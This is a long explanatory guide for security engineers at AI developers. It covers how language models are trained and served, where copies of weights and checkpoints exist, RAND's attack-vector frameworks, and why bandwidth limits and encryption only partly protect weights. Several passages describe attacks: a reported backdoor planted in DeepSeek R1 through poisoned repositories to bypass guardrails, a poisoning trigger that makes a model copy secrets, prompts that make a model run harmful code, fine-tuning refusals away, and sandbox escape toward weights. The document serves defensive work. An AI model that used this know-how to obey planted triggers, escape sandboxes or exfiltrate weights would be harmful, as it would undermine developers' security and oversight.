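# Machine learning knowledge that experienced security professionals lack when joining AI developers

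## How a language model is built and run

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable ones and need security engineers to protect them. An engineer who joins one of these companies may have ten years of experience in intrusion, identity, networks and incident response, most of which still applies. But the asset is unfamiliar. It is a very large collection of numbers that no programmer wrote, and the company can earn money from it only by keeping it loaded on internet-facing systems.

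That difference changes where the weak points are. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) examines generative AI systems part by part, from training data to deployment interface, and identifies 31 classes of vulnerability. Most differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws, and many arise from the composition of the data or the way learning works. To find such weaknesses, an engineer has to know how developers make a model.

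### Weights and a single training step

Language models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, describes neural networks as layers of simple connected units in which every connection has a strength, called a weight. In practice, the computer runs each layer mostly by multiplying a list of numbers by a large grid of weights to produce another list. Most leading models arrange their layers in a design called the transformer, whose attention mechanism gives more influence to the most relevant parts of the input.

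The code around the weights can be short. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, contains the entire algorithm for training and using a small model in 200 lines of Python with no outside libraries, and he considers everything beyond that to be efficiency. A large developer's codebase is far bigger because efficiency across thousands of processors is hard to achieve, but the model's abilities are stored in the weights.

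Training sets those numbers, starting from random ones. The training text is split into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Each training step has four parts: prediction, loss, gradient and update. Suppose the text reads "The engineer restarted the router", the model has processed the first four words, and its vocabulary holds only four possible next tokens. The model gives each candidate a score, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all four.

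| Candidate token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| server | 2.0 | 64.4% |
| router | 1.0 | 23.7% |
| clock | 0.0 | 8.7% |
| banana | −1.0 | 3.2% |

The loss measures how bad the prediction was. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, here −ln(0.237), or 1.44. If the model had given "router" a probability of 100%, the loss would have been zero.

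The next step is to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Suppose the logit for "router" is a single weight of 0.5 multiplied by an internal value of 2.0. (A real logit adds up thousands of such products.) The loss changes with that logit at a rate of 0.237 − 1 = −0.763, so it changes with the weight at a rate of −0.763 × 2.0, or about −1.53. The minus sign means that raising the weight lowers the loss. An algorithm called backpropagation computes these rates for all the weights, layer by layer from the output backwards.

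The update then moves each weight a small distance against its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes from 0.5 to about 0.65. If nothing else changes, running the model on the same four words again gives "router" a probability of 29.6%, and the loss is 1.22.

Real training runs usually adjust the step size for each weight. The common Adam method, shown in Schogini's *Building GPT in Pure Python*, a walk-through of Karpathy's code, does this by keeping two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient squared. These averages are the optimizer state. A real step also covers many predictions at once and changes all the weights together. Training takes a great many steps. The first stage for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), ended at step 1,907,359, according to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026),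 a study that continued the run from there.

Engineers cannot review changes to a model the way they review changes to source code, by reading each line and working out what it does. A single training step may slightly change practically every number in the model, and no single change has a meaning that a reviewer could check. A cryptographic hash can still show that someone has changed the file, but not whether the change did any harm.

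### What pretraining and post-training add

Pretraining repeats this step over an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (2025), AI2's account of a later open model, describes a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text for pretraining, then 2 trillion tokens of specialised data for a "midtraining" stage and 640 billion for teaching the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has had little training as an assistant. Given a question, it may produce more questions instead of an answer.

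Post-training further changes the base model's weights, using different data and different measures of success. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training does inside a model, followed OLMo 2 7B, a model with about seven billion weights, through its stages. The developers began with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same prediction loss as before to examples of good answers. They then used direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of answers to one prompt and shifts the weights so that the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes answers and a program checks them, for instance against the known solution to a math problem. The update then makes the token choices that produced the correct answers more likely.

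Other developers order the training stages differently. Apertus 1.5 8B, another open model in the same study, had reinforcement learning before preference optimization, then a final alignment stage. AI2 trained three lines of models from the Olmo 3 7B base model. One was for explicit reasoning, one was for conversation, and the third applied reinforcement learning to the base without fine-tuning it first. Together, the base, the three lines and the intermediate stages that AI2 published make up at least seven sets of weights.

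Post-training needs no less protection than pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computing when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pretraining.

Post-training also produces most of a model's refusals of dangerous requests, which are encoded in the same weights as its grammar and its knowledge of chemistry. This is awkward for anyone used to access control, because an administrator has no policy file to lock, and anyone who can train the weights further can train the refusals away.

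### From a prompt to an answer

Inference means running a trained model. The serving software splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each with a list of numbers. The layers of weights transform those lists, and the last layer produces one logit for every token in the vocabulary, which has tens of thousands of tokens or more in a real model. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

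Operators can sharpen or flatten the odds with a setting called temperature. The software divides the logits by this number before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the value in Schogini's walk-through, the probability of "server" in the table above rises from 64% to 86%. At ordinary settings, the same prompt can therefore give different answers on different runs, so a tester who sees a harmful output once may not be able to reproduce it.

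Many current models also produce a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text generated token by token in the same loop before the final answer. Running the loop does not change the weights, so a conversation serves only as input and has no lasting effect on the model unless the developer stores the text and later trains on it.

Inference needs the model's weights, decrypted, in the memory of the machines that serve it, whereas a database server can answer a query by reading a few rows. Encryption on disk therefore protects the weights only until they are loaded. The developer also cannot simply isolate those machines. In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk by Dan Lahav and Sella Nevo, who helped write a well-known study of weight security, Lahav contrasted organisations that build weapons in isolated places with AI developers, which are in effect startups whose product has to be reachable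 from the whole world.

### What there is to protect

Building and running a model in this way leaves a developer with several kinds of asset.

- Weights, both in the version that customers use and in every experimental or intermediate version.
- Checkpoints, the saved states of a training run, which hold the weights and usually the optimizer state. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* began from one that AI2 had published, and its own mid-training run saved another every 1,000 updates.
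- Training data. Besides the pretraining text there are much smaller sets for each stage of post-training. The same study pinned each of these to an exact revision, much as a careful programmer pins a software dependency.
- Code for preparing data, training and serving, with its configuration files.
- Evaluation sets, the questions and tasks that developers use to measure a model. AI2 built a suite of them to guide its decisions while training the Olmo 3 base model. If the questions leak into training data, a model can memorise the answers and the scores stop meaning much.
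- Reasoning traces, which are raw material as well as output. AI2 deliberately put some into Olmo 3's base training to prepare for post-training.
- Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make training or inference work better.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, gives security teams at AI developers and the policymakers who deal with them a common vocabulary. It starts with the weights because they combine the results of everything the developer paid for. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only two other things to run the model. One is computing power for inference, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) at the time. The other is the model's architecture, the layout of its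 layers, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

Weights are also easier to defend than the architecture or the training data. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, so a network monitor might detect a copy being sent out, and few employees need to read the raw file. An engineer can remember the architecture, and much of the training data was already public.

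RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or individual techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. It sorted them into nine categories, ranging from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. It also defined five classes of attacker and five matching security levels. Level 1 should stop an amateur, while level 5 should plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach level 5.

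Only one of the nine categories is specific to AI, and it contains five of the 38 vectors. Three of these let an attacker run code on the developer's systems: exploiting existing flaws in machine learning software, tampering with that software before the developer installs it, and writing prompts that cause a model with access to a code interpreter to run harmful code. The other two use the model's answers. In model extraction, an attacker calculates weights from many answers, and in distillation, the attacker trains a new model to imitate the original.

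By that count, an experienced engineer already knows most of the attack vectors, as RAND expected. The count somewhat overstates what a newcomer knows, though. One of the "ordinary" vectors is extra, less secure copies of sensitive data, and RAND's examples include checkpoints left over from training. An engineer who does not know that training produces checkpoints will not look for them. RAND also thought that attacks on machine learning software might require less skill with vulnerabilities than usual and more knowledge of machine learning, the reverse of the balance on most security teams.

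The AI-specific part of the framework has the weakest evidence. RAND interviewed 32 experts, eight of them senior security staff at leading AI companies. It then scored how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, using the rough centre of the experts' opinions. The experts largely agreed about conventional digital intrusion, but on the AI-specific vectors they agreed mainly that nobody could be sure. Their views of model extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

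### Why insights are harder to contain than weights

Two years later, RAND extended the framework to the last item in the list of assets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern pretraining, such as a better architecture or a way of cleaning data, and others concern post-training or cheaper inference. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief can use a stolen model at once, but a stolen training method can improve every later model the thief trains, provided the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it.

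A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, and RAND's level 2 for weights already bans them from laptops. An insight is harder to confine because the same training recipe may exist in code, in a design document, on a slide for management and in the memory of everyone who worked on it. An insight can also be short enough to convey in a sentence, so a limit on outgoing network traffic, which is quite useful against the theft of terabytes, does not prevent it from leaking. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that an idea like the attention mechanism behind the transformer, which is among the most valuable in the field, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

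Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 attack vectors, 38 of them inherited from the 2024 work. The six new ones are mostly about people and sight lines:

- former employees
- elicitation, meaning conversation designed to draw out secrets
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
- poisoned training data that makes a model copy insights to a less protected place when a trigger appears

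The two RAND lists differ by more than the six vectors added to the original 38. Distillation appears only in the 2024 list, and leakage through AI coding assistants appears only in the 2026 list but is not among the six. A citation of a vector from "the RAND list" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the year.

The same five levels apply here, and an organisation may reasonably choose a different level for its weights than for its insights. The measures below are examples from much longer benchmarks.

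| Level | Upper end of the attacker's resources | Example for weights (RAND) | Example for insights (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, $1,000 | Access logs | Threat detection on key devices |
| 2 | One professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers | Sharing only with teams that need to know |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | Access only through software that hinders copying | Formal compartments with codewords |
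| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state support | Hardware limits on output rate | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, state support | Completely isolated network | No one in two top compartments; no remote work |

The main defence for insights is to divide staff and systems into compartments, each of which can see only one body of secrets, but this makes results harder to share. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a data researcher who wants to know how a training recipe responds to different mixtures of data. At security level 3, she receives a sanitised summary, and the transfer sets off an alert because it is the first between the two teams. At level 5, she does not know who works on the recipe, and two people bring her the answer on removable media. Much of machine learning research consists of comparing such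 results, so the highest levels would slow that research.

This framework also rests on expert judgement, from 20 workshop participants. Four had a background in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence attacks, but only one in AI research. The participants rated human intelligence attacks the most serious threat. That is plausible for secrets that people remember, but a panel with more researchers might have ranked the threats, or the drawbacks of compartmentalising information, differently.

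### Copying, altering and using without permission

Both RAND frameworks deal mainly with theft. A developer faces three harms, and they call for different responses.

Copying gives someone else the model, or enough of it to be useful. Sella Nevo, lead author of the 2024 work, explained in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that a thief who runs the model independently escapes any monitoring on the developer's own service. The thief can also remove trained-in guardrails by further fine-tuning. A stolen password stops working when its owner changes it, but a developer that discovers the theft of its weights a day later has no way to disable the copy.

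Altering a model means changing what it does while it stays in its owner's possession. An attacker might reduce its performance on certain tasks or plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that this harm gets too little attention compared with theft. It gives the example of a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by putting malicious text into public code repositories that ended up in the training data. The backdoor let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. Pliny never needed access to DeepSeek's network, so defences designed to detect intrusions would have missed the attack. A developer that notices such a change can return to an earlier checkpoint if it can work out which ones are unaffected.

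Unauthorized use of a model does not move or change its weights. The user may have a stolen account key, a legitimate account and a prompt that gets past the refusals, or a foothold inside the company that gives access to an internal version with fewer safeguards. RAND excluded misuse of legitimate interfaces from its 2024 report. Unauthorized use is the easiest of these harms to stop once it is noticed, because the developer still controls the service and can close the account. It can also lead to copying. In adversarial distillation, a customer violates the owner's terms by collecting a model's answers and training a rival model on them, and the customer still has those answers after the account is closed.

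## Checkpoints and copies of the weights during training

Ordinary training software makes hundreds or thousands of copies of a model's weights and moves them between machines before any customer uses the model. To protect the weights, a security engineer has to know where each copy comes from and which people and programs can read or change it.

### From random numbers to thousands of chips

A training run begins with initialization, when the code sets the model's weights to random numbers. The weights are worthless to a thief at that point, but they become more valuable as training proceeds, so a copy from the final week of training may be worth nearly as much as the finished model.

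Developers train models on GPUs, chips that perform many multiplications at once, and a large model does not fit on one. The GPUs that Meta used for its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model have 80 GB of memory each. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, describes splitting one complete set of weights across 128 GPUs in 16 servers. Each server held different layers, and its eight GPUs each held a slice of the same grids of weights. The main stage of training used 16,384 GPUs, enough for 128 complete sets, which processed different text and pooled their gradients after each step.

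Splitting a model this way protects it less than it may seem to. No machine holds the whole model, but each piece is readable on its own, and an intruder who controls the right 16 of about 2,000 servers has all of it.

The training process can read and write every weight, and so can administrators of the servers it runs on and anyone whose code the job runs. Whoever approves a change to training code is therefore in effect granting write access to the weights. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers restarted jobs 9,582 times in three months to change code or data, which made up 17% of all recorded incidents. ByteDance's system holds non-urgent changes until the next failure, or for 24 hours by default, and then applies them to the running job.

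### What a checkpoint contains

The training software regularly saves a checkpoint so that it can resume after a failure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists typical contents: the weights, the optimizer state, the step counter, the state of the random number generators and a few settings that change during the run. The software also has to record its place in the training data. The weights alone are enough to run the model, and the rest lets training resume where it stopped.

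For a model of Llama 3's size, a common layout gives these figures:

| Part | Bytes per weight | Size for 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as used in calculations | 2 | 0.81 TB |
| Full-precision copy of the weights | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 3.24 TB |
| Total | 14 | 5.67 TB |

The full-precision copy exists because many updates are so small that rounding to 2 bytes would erase them. Wan and colleagues say the Adam optimizer needs six times as much memory as the weights, which matches the table if the full-precision copy is counted with the optimizer (12 bytes for the optimizer and 2 for the weights). Some developers leave out the 2-byte copy, since rounding the 4-byte one recreates it.

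A thief who only wants to run the model can discard six-sevenths of the checkpoint. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, shrinks the rest further. At 4 bits per weight, this model takes up about 0.2 TB, one twenty-eighth of the full checkpoint, though it loses some accuracy. A network alarm triggered only by transfers the size of a full checkpoint would therefore miss the copy a thief is most likely to send.

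A checkpoint is usually split across multiple files. Each GPU saves its own piece in parallel, and Meta's pieces ranged from 1 MB to 4 GB. A tool that searches storage for one enormous file may miss the checkpoint.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book on testing and serving models, also uses "checkpoint" to mean the exact model under test, including any quantized version. A researcher who asks for "access to the checkpoint" may want 5.67 TB of data, including optimizer state, or a small file used only to run the model, so the security team should ask which.

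### Why runs save so often

In most large training runs, all the GPUs work in step, so if one fails, the whole job stops and has to restart from the last checkpoint. One Meta training run had 466 interruptions over 54 days, 419 of them unplanned. Meta attributed about 78% of the unplanned ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

Frequent saving costs time, but so does redoing lost work. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, shows how to balance the two. Suppose a save takes C minutes, the run saves every s minutes, and F failures happen per day. A day has 1,440 minutes, so saving costs 1,440 × C / s minutes. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, so failures cost F × s / 2. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which gives

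s = √(2 × C × 1,440 / F).

Since 1,440 / F is the mean time between failures, this is the formula John Young published in 1974: √(2 × time to save × mean time between failures).

Meta's 419 unplanned interruptions over 54 days average one every 186 minutes. If a save takes one minute, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes, which gives about 4,000 saves over the run. Later papers often quote 2.78 hours between failures for this run. That figure counts all 466 interruptions, including planned ones, though Wan and colleagues describe it as the rate of hardware failures. Using it would shorten the interval between saves by only a minute.

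The assumption that a save takes one minute matters more, because faster storage leads to more copies. Meta's storage could write 2 TB per second, so saving 5.67 TB would take under three seconds. At that speed, the formula gives a save roughly every four minutes and more than 18,000 saves in all.

Checkpoint intervals vary widely. DeepSeek's cluster typically saved every five minutes, according to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), and the Ling-1T team chose 48 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a much smaller run on 504 GPUs, which averaged 56 hours between failures and saved every 2.2 hours during one stage. ByteDance saved after every step, which slowed training by less than 1%.

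Saving can add so little time to training because the weights change only during the short update at the end of each step. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes how software copies them in the background during the rest of the step, from the GPU to the server's ordinary memory, and then writes them to disk. An engineer who protects only the storage system will miss the copies in that memory.

### Restarting without a file

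Larger clusters fail more often. The Llama 3 run had about 3.8 unplanned interruptions per thousand servers per day. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 2.3 for a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, so the machines had become more dependable. But at 100,000 GPUs, it puts the time between failures at 18 minutes. The paper describes that figure as an estimate in one place and as production data in another, and 18 minutes is shorter than the 32,000-GPU rate would predict if failures grew in proportion to the number of servers.

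A restart at that size took up to ten minutes, which left as little as eight minutes in every 18 for training. Saving more often does not help much here because, as *SPARe* (2026) explains, Young's formula minimises lost work, while at this scale the restart itself accounts for most of the delay.

Meta divided the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each holding a complete copy of the model and optimizer state, so that when a GPU fails, only its replica stops. The recovering machines then fetch the latest state over HTTP from the memory of machines in a healthy replica. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised productive time from 44% to 80%. The system still writes a checkpoint to permanent storage, but only every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes.

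The design also puts complete copies of the model in several data centre buildings, and any healthy machine can send its share of the weights to another. ByteDance does something similar, storing backups in the memory and on the drives of other machines. It chooses those machines so that if a whole group fails together, the group's backups survive. A security engineer reviewing such a system should ask how a healthy machine verifies the machine requesting its weights, because storage permissions do not cover that check.

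These restarts rarely involve people. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days, and automation handled the rest. The accounts that read checkpoints most often therefore belong to software, and a developer can remove read access from most of its staff without slowing recovery.

The regular pattern can also help defenders spot unusual activity. In the 504-GPU study, spikes in writes to shared storage showed when each save had happened. Writes on that scale are routine, but a large read that matches no restart, evaluation or new experiment is worth investigating.

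### Debugging, evaluation and branching

Some staff need to look at saved weights. Faulty hardware can corrupt a calculation without stopping the training job. Salpekar and colleagues traced one such case to 32 neighbouring weights, out of two trillion, that had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Meta's engineers find the machines responsible by repeating the same training steps on many hosts and comparing the resulting checkpoints, which should be identical.

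Evaluators need much less access to the weights. They load a copy onto inference machines and measure the answers. The serving software reads the weights, and the evaluators see only text or scores. Similarly, the people Meta hired to compare answers during post-training needed only to chat with the several models Meta offered them after each round.

Experiments create new copies of the weights. Meta trained a separate model to score answers, starting from a pretrained checkpoint of Llama 3, and took the main model through six rounds of post-training. At each stage, it averaged the weights of models from experiments with different data or settings. The final pretrained model was also an average of several checkpoints from the end of the run, so the released model can be partly made from the weights in an old checkpoint.

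A researcher who starts a new training run from an existing checkpoint needs to read that checkpoint and save the new ones elsewhere, but does not need to overwrite the original. The developer should withhold permission to overwrite it, because someone who can replace a checkpoint can alter every model later trained from it and, with some file formats, run code on the machines that load it.

### Weights in motion during reinforcement learning

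During reinforcement learning, the weights often move between machines rather than staying in a file at rest. The method needs a constant supply of the model's own answers, so developers usually run two groups of machines. Inference machines use the current weights to attempt tasks, and each attempt is called a rollout. Training machines use the scored rollouts to update the weights, then send the new version back, and the cycle repeats. *MOLT* (2026), which describes one such system, explains that the two copies must agree closely because the trainer has to reproduce the probabilities with which the inference copy chose each token.

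The inference side can use more GPUs than the training side. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a configuration of up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for inference, and more than 80 million rollouts. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a smaller system in which the trainer sends about 260 GB of weights to six inference engines after every step. Each update takes 15 to 18 seconds, mostly spent gathering, converting and loading the weights.

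The search company Perplexity built a much faster method, which Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *fabric-lib*, describe in detail. It works in this order:

1. At the start of the run, a controller collects the name, shape and location of every weight on every machine. It works out which training GPU will send what to which inference GPU, and when.
2. After each training step, the training GPUs reassemble their pieces and, where necessary, reduce their precision.
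3. Each training GPU writes its share straight into the memory of the inference GPUs, using remote direct memory access (RDMA), a networking technique that bypasses the operating system during the transfer.

Transferring the weights of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs took 1.2 seconds. Earlier systems needed 10 to 100 seconds for models of similar size.

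The sender writes directly into the memory of the receiving machines, which take no part in the transfer. It needs only a memory address and an access key, which the machines exchange in advance. No program opens a file, so disk encryption, file permissions and download logs do not apply. Security software that monitors operating system calls will not detect the data arriving either. The controls that still apply are those that restrict which machines can join the job, what code they run and which networks they can reach. An alarm on large transfers within the cluster is useless because terabyte transfers are routine.

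Not every design keeps the weights on the GPUs, and the differences matter to a defender:

- *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes transfers directly between GPUs, with no stop in ordinary memory or storage.
- An internal system at Meta copied the weights into server memory after each step. Each inference server then fetched them and assembled the full model in its own memory, according to Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026), in *WeightBridge*.
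- *RLBoost* (2025) uses preemptible machines, which a cloud provider rents out cheaply and can take back at short notice. Each machine pulls the latest weights when it joins.
- *AReaL-DTE* (2026) sends only the weights that have changed. Between clusters, it does so by uploading and downloading files. A thief who already had an older copy could keep it current by stealing these much smaller updates.

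Jiang and colleagues observed a production job in which GPUs spent up to 27% of their time waiting for weights, so developers will resist a control that adds a few seconds to every transfer. They also gave an AI coding agent their faster transfer library, and the agent connected it to an existing training system in 24.5 minutes of working time. Code that handles every weight in the model may therefore be written by an agent, and reviewers should treat that code as sensitive.

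Weight updates also complicate investigations. The system in the Laguna report pauses a rollout while new weights arrive, so no single step of a task mixes two versions. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) used in-flight updates, which replace the weights while rollouts are running, so the beginning and end of one answer can come from different versions of the model. To reproduce a suspicious output, an investigator needs a log of which version produced which tokens, as well as the versions themselves, which the run may never have saved to disk.

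The sandboxes that run alongside the inference machines are also a risk. Nemotron's software engineering tasks required hundreds of these isolated environments, in which the model edits and runs code. Their results have to reach the training system, so an escape from a sandbox could be a step towards the weights.

### Which old checkpoints still matter

Policies on deleting old checkpoints differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends keeping the last three and deleting older ones automatically. The developers of *Compass* (2024), a language model for South-East Asia, moved each checkpoint to a remote repository so that they could resume training from any of them. Large developers may not need to delete checkpoints to save space. Some 4,000 full checkpoints of the 405-billion-parameter model would take up about 23 PB, a tenth of the 240 PB in Meta's storage system.

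Deletion rules also have to cover every copy of a checkpoint. The guide's design saves each checkpoint to a fast local drive and then to cloud storage, and other systems add copies in the memory of neighbouring machines. A rule that clears only the cloud folder leaves the other copies in place.

A checkpoint's age and release status are poor guides to how dangerous it is. One saved before safety training lacks the released model's refusals, so anyone who can query it, including an insider who never copies a file, gets answers that the public version would refuse to give. A thief who steals it also doesn't have to train the refusals away. But a base model follows instructions poorly, which makes it less useful to an amateur.

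The most worrying checkpoints combine late-stage skills with little safety training. Whether they exist depends on the order of the training stages. For Apertus 1.5 8B, where alignment came last, a checkpoint from just before that stage would have the skills but not the alignment training. Other developers train skills and alignment in separate models. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, an "agentic" teacher model scored 80.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the merged model that combined it with an alignment teacher scored 81.1. These scores show that an intermediate model can be almost as capable as the final one, though they do not measure how often either model refuses harmful requests. A company that reserves its strictest controls for the model its customers use would leave the teacher less protected.

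Deleting everything but the final model would also be a mistake, because the developer would have no earlier version to restore after tampering, and researchers need intermediate checkpoints to study how abilities and faults develop. A reasonable policy is to keep a few checkpoints from the end of each training stage, protect them the same way as the released weights, and delete the optimizer state from those that nobody will train further.

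RAND's measure of giving staff access only through software that hinders copying suits evaluation, which usually needs only answers or token probabilities. It is less suited to research into a model's internal workings, because the researcher may want to inspect any layer, change a few weights or resume training with different data, and an interface designed in advance will not offer every such operation. The developer can let researchers submit code to run inside the guarded cluster where the weights are kept, but that code could leak the weights, so someone has to review it or limit how much output it returns. Researchers then wait longer for each experiment and probably drop some of the exploratory ones.

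## Copies of the weights from release to retirement

When a developer releases a model, one chosen checkpoint becomes hundreds of working copies, some of them on other companies' computers. Almost every step between the training cluster and the customer leaves another copy. For a model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3, which has 405 billion weights, a copy stored at 2 bytes per weight takes up 810 GB.

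### From checkpoint to running service

A conversion job reads the 5.67 TB checkpoint, drops the optimizer state, joins the pieces that the training GPUs saved separately, and writes the weights in the layout that the serving software requires. The job needs read access to the whole checkpoint, and it leaves a finished model, and often temporary files, on whatever disk it used.

The next step is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that models commonly run at a half or a quarter of their original size. In a simple 4-bit scheme, a group of neighbouring weights shares one scale, and each weight becomes a whole number from −8 to 7. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.137 becomes 6.85, which rounds to 7. The chip later multiplies 7 by 0.02 and uses 0.14. The whole model shrinks to about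 203 GB, plus a little for the scales. If customers use this version, it is nearly as useful to a thief as the original, so it needs the same protection.

The serving software then splits the model across accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). At 2 bytes per weight, the model is too big for a server with eight 80 GB GPUs, so one working copy occupies two servers. The 4-bit version fits on four of these GPUs, with room left for data from users' conversations.

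One working set can serve a limited number of people, so the developer runs many sets in several regions. Storage in each region usually holds a copy, and each server may keep another on its own drive to restart quickly. Some of the regions belong to partners. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6 as available on its own service and on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

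Partners add to the list of possible thieves. An online critique, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, points out that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, which must include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) requires partners to have equivalent controls, including insider threat protections, audit logs and approval for access to deployed models. But the partners' staff operate those controls, so the developer has to check that they work.

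Every update repeats the whole process. A cautious developer sends a small share of traffic to the new version first and keeps copies of the old one ready in case it has to roll back. Once the old version stops receiving traffic, it disappears from the dashboards that engineers watch, and those copies are easy to forget.

Withdrawing a model from customers doesn't delete its weights. Storage services can retain earlier versions of a deleted file, and backups and server drives hold more copies. If the developer encrypted each stored copy with a separate key, destroying that key makes the copy and any forgotten backups of it unreadable. Copies already decrypted in memory remain until the serving process stops and the machine clears or reuses the memory.

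### Where encryption stops helping

Disk encryption stops protecting the weights once a server loads them, because the GPU can't do the model's multiplications on values under ordinary encryption. The decrypted weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the service runs, which may be months.

A web server can check a password against a hash without storing the password itself, but an inference server can't run a model at practical speed without access to the weights themselves. Anyone who controls the serving process, or has full administrative rights on the machine, can usually read the weights. Keeping the decryption key in a separate service does not help, because the compromised server is authorized to retrieve it. A crash can also expose the weights if the operating system saves memory to an ordinary file for debugging.

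Confidential computing uses hardware to protect memory from the machine's own administrators. It reduces the number of people and programs that can read the weights, but the chip still computes on decrypted weights inside the protected hardware.

Encryption still helps if a drive is stolen or someone makes a storage folder public by mistake. It works best for an archived model, which no server needs to load.

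### Adapters and smaller models

Some derivatives are far smaller than the original. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) describes low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model without changing its existing weights. For a grid of weights W, training produces two thin grids, B and A, and the adapted model uses W + BA. The file that holds B and A is called an adapter.

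If W has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, it contains 268 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 524,288 numbers, or 1/512 as many. At that ratio, an adapter for the whole 810 GB model takes up about 1.6 GB.

An adapter does nothing without its base model, so a thief who steals only the adapter gains little unless the base is public or the thief already has it, in which case the adapter may be the only missing part. The adapter may also reveal something about the customer data used to train it. Someone who can replace an adapter can change the model's behaviour without touching the guarded base file, so adapters need the same protection against tampering as the base. If an engineer calculates W + BA and saves the result, that file is a complete model and needs full protection.

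Developers also use distillation legitimately, to train smaller models on the answers of their larger ones. The protection a smaller model needs depends on what it can do, whichever model's answers it was trained on. Anthropic already varies protection by capability. In February 2026, it required its stronger safeguards for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 but not for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

A model variant that refuses fewer requests needs at least as much protection as the public model, and so does a checkpoint from before safety training. Anthropic trained one such variant, Claude Gov, to refuse fewer requests relevant to national security. Claude Gov runs on Amazon's clouds for secret and top secret work, and Anthropic did not monitor how people used it there.

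### Limits on outbound data

A customer database can leave a network in minutes even on a slow connection, so few security teams count on bandwidth to stop a theft. Model weights are large enough for bandwidth to matter. The transfer time is the size in bits divided by the speed, so the 810 GB copy takes 810 × 8 / 1 = 6,480 seconds (1.8 hours) at 1 Gbit/s.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
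|---|---|---|---|
| Full training checkpoint | 5.67 TB | 12.6 hours | 52.5 days |
| Weights at 16 bits each | 810 GB | 1.8 hours | 7.5 days |
| Weights at 4 bits each | 203 GB | 27 minutes | 1.9 days |
| Weights at 1.15 bits each | 58 GB | 8 minutes | 13 hours |
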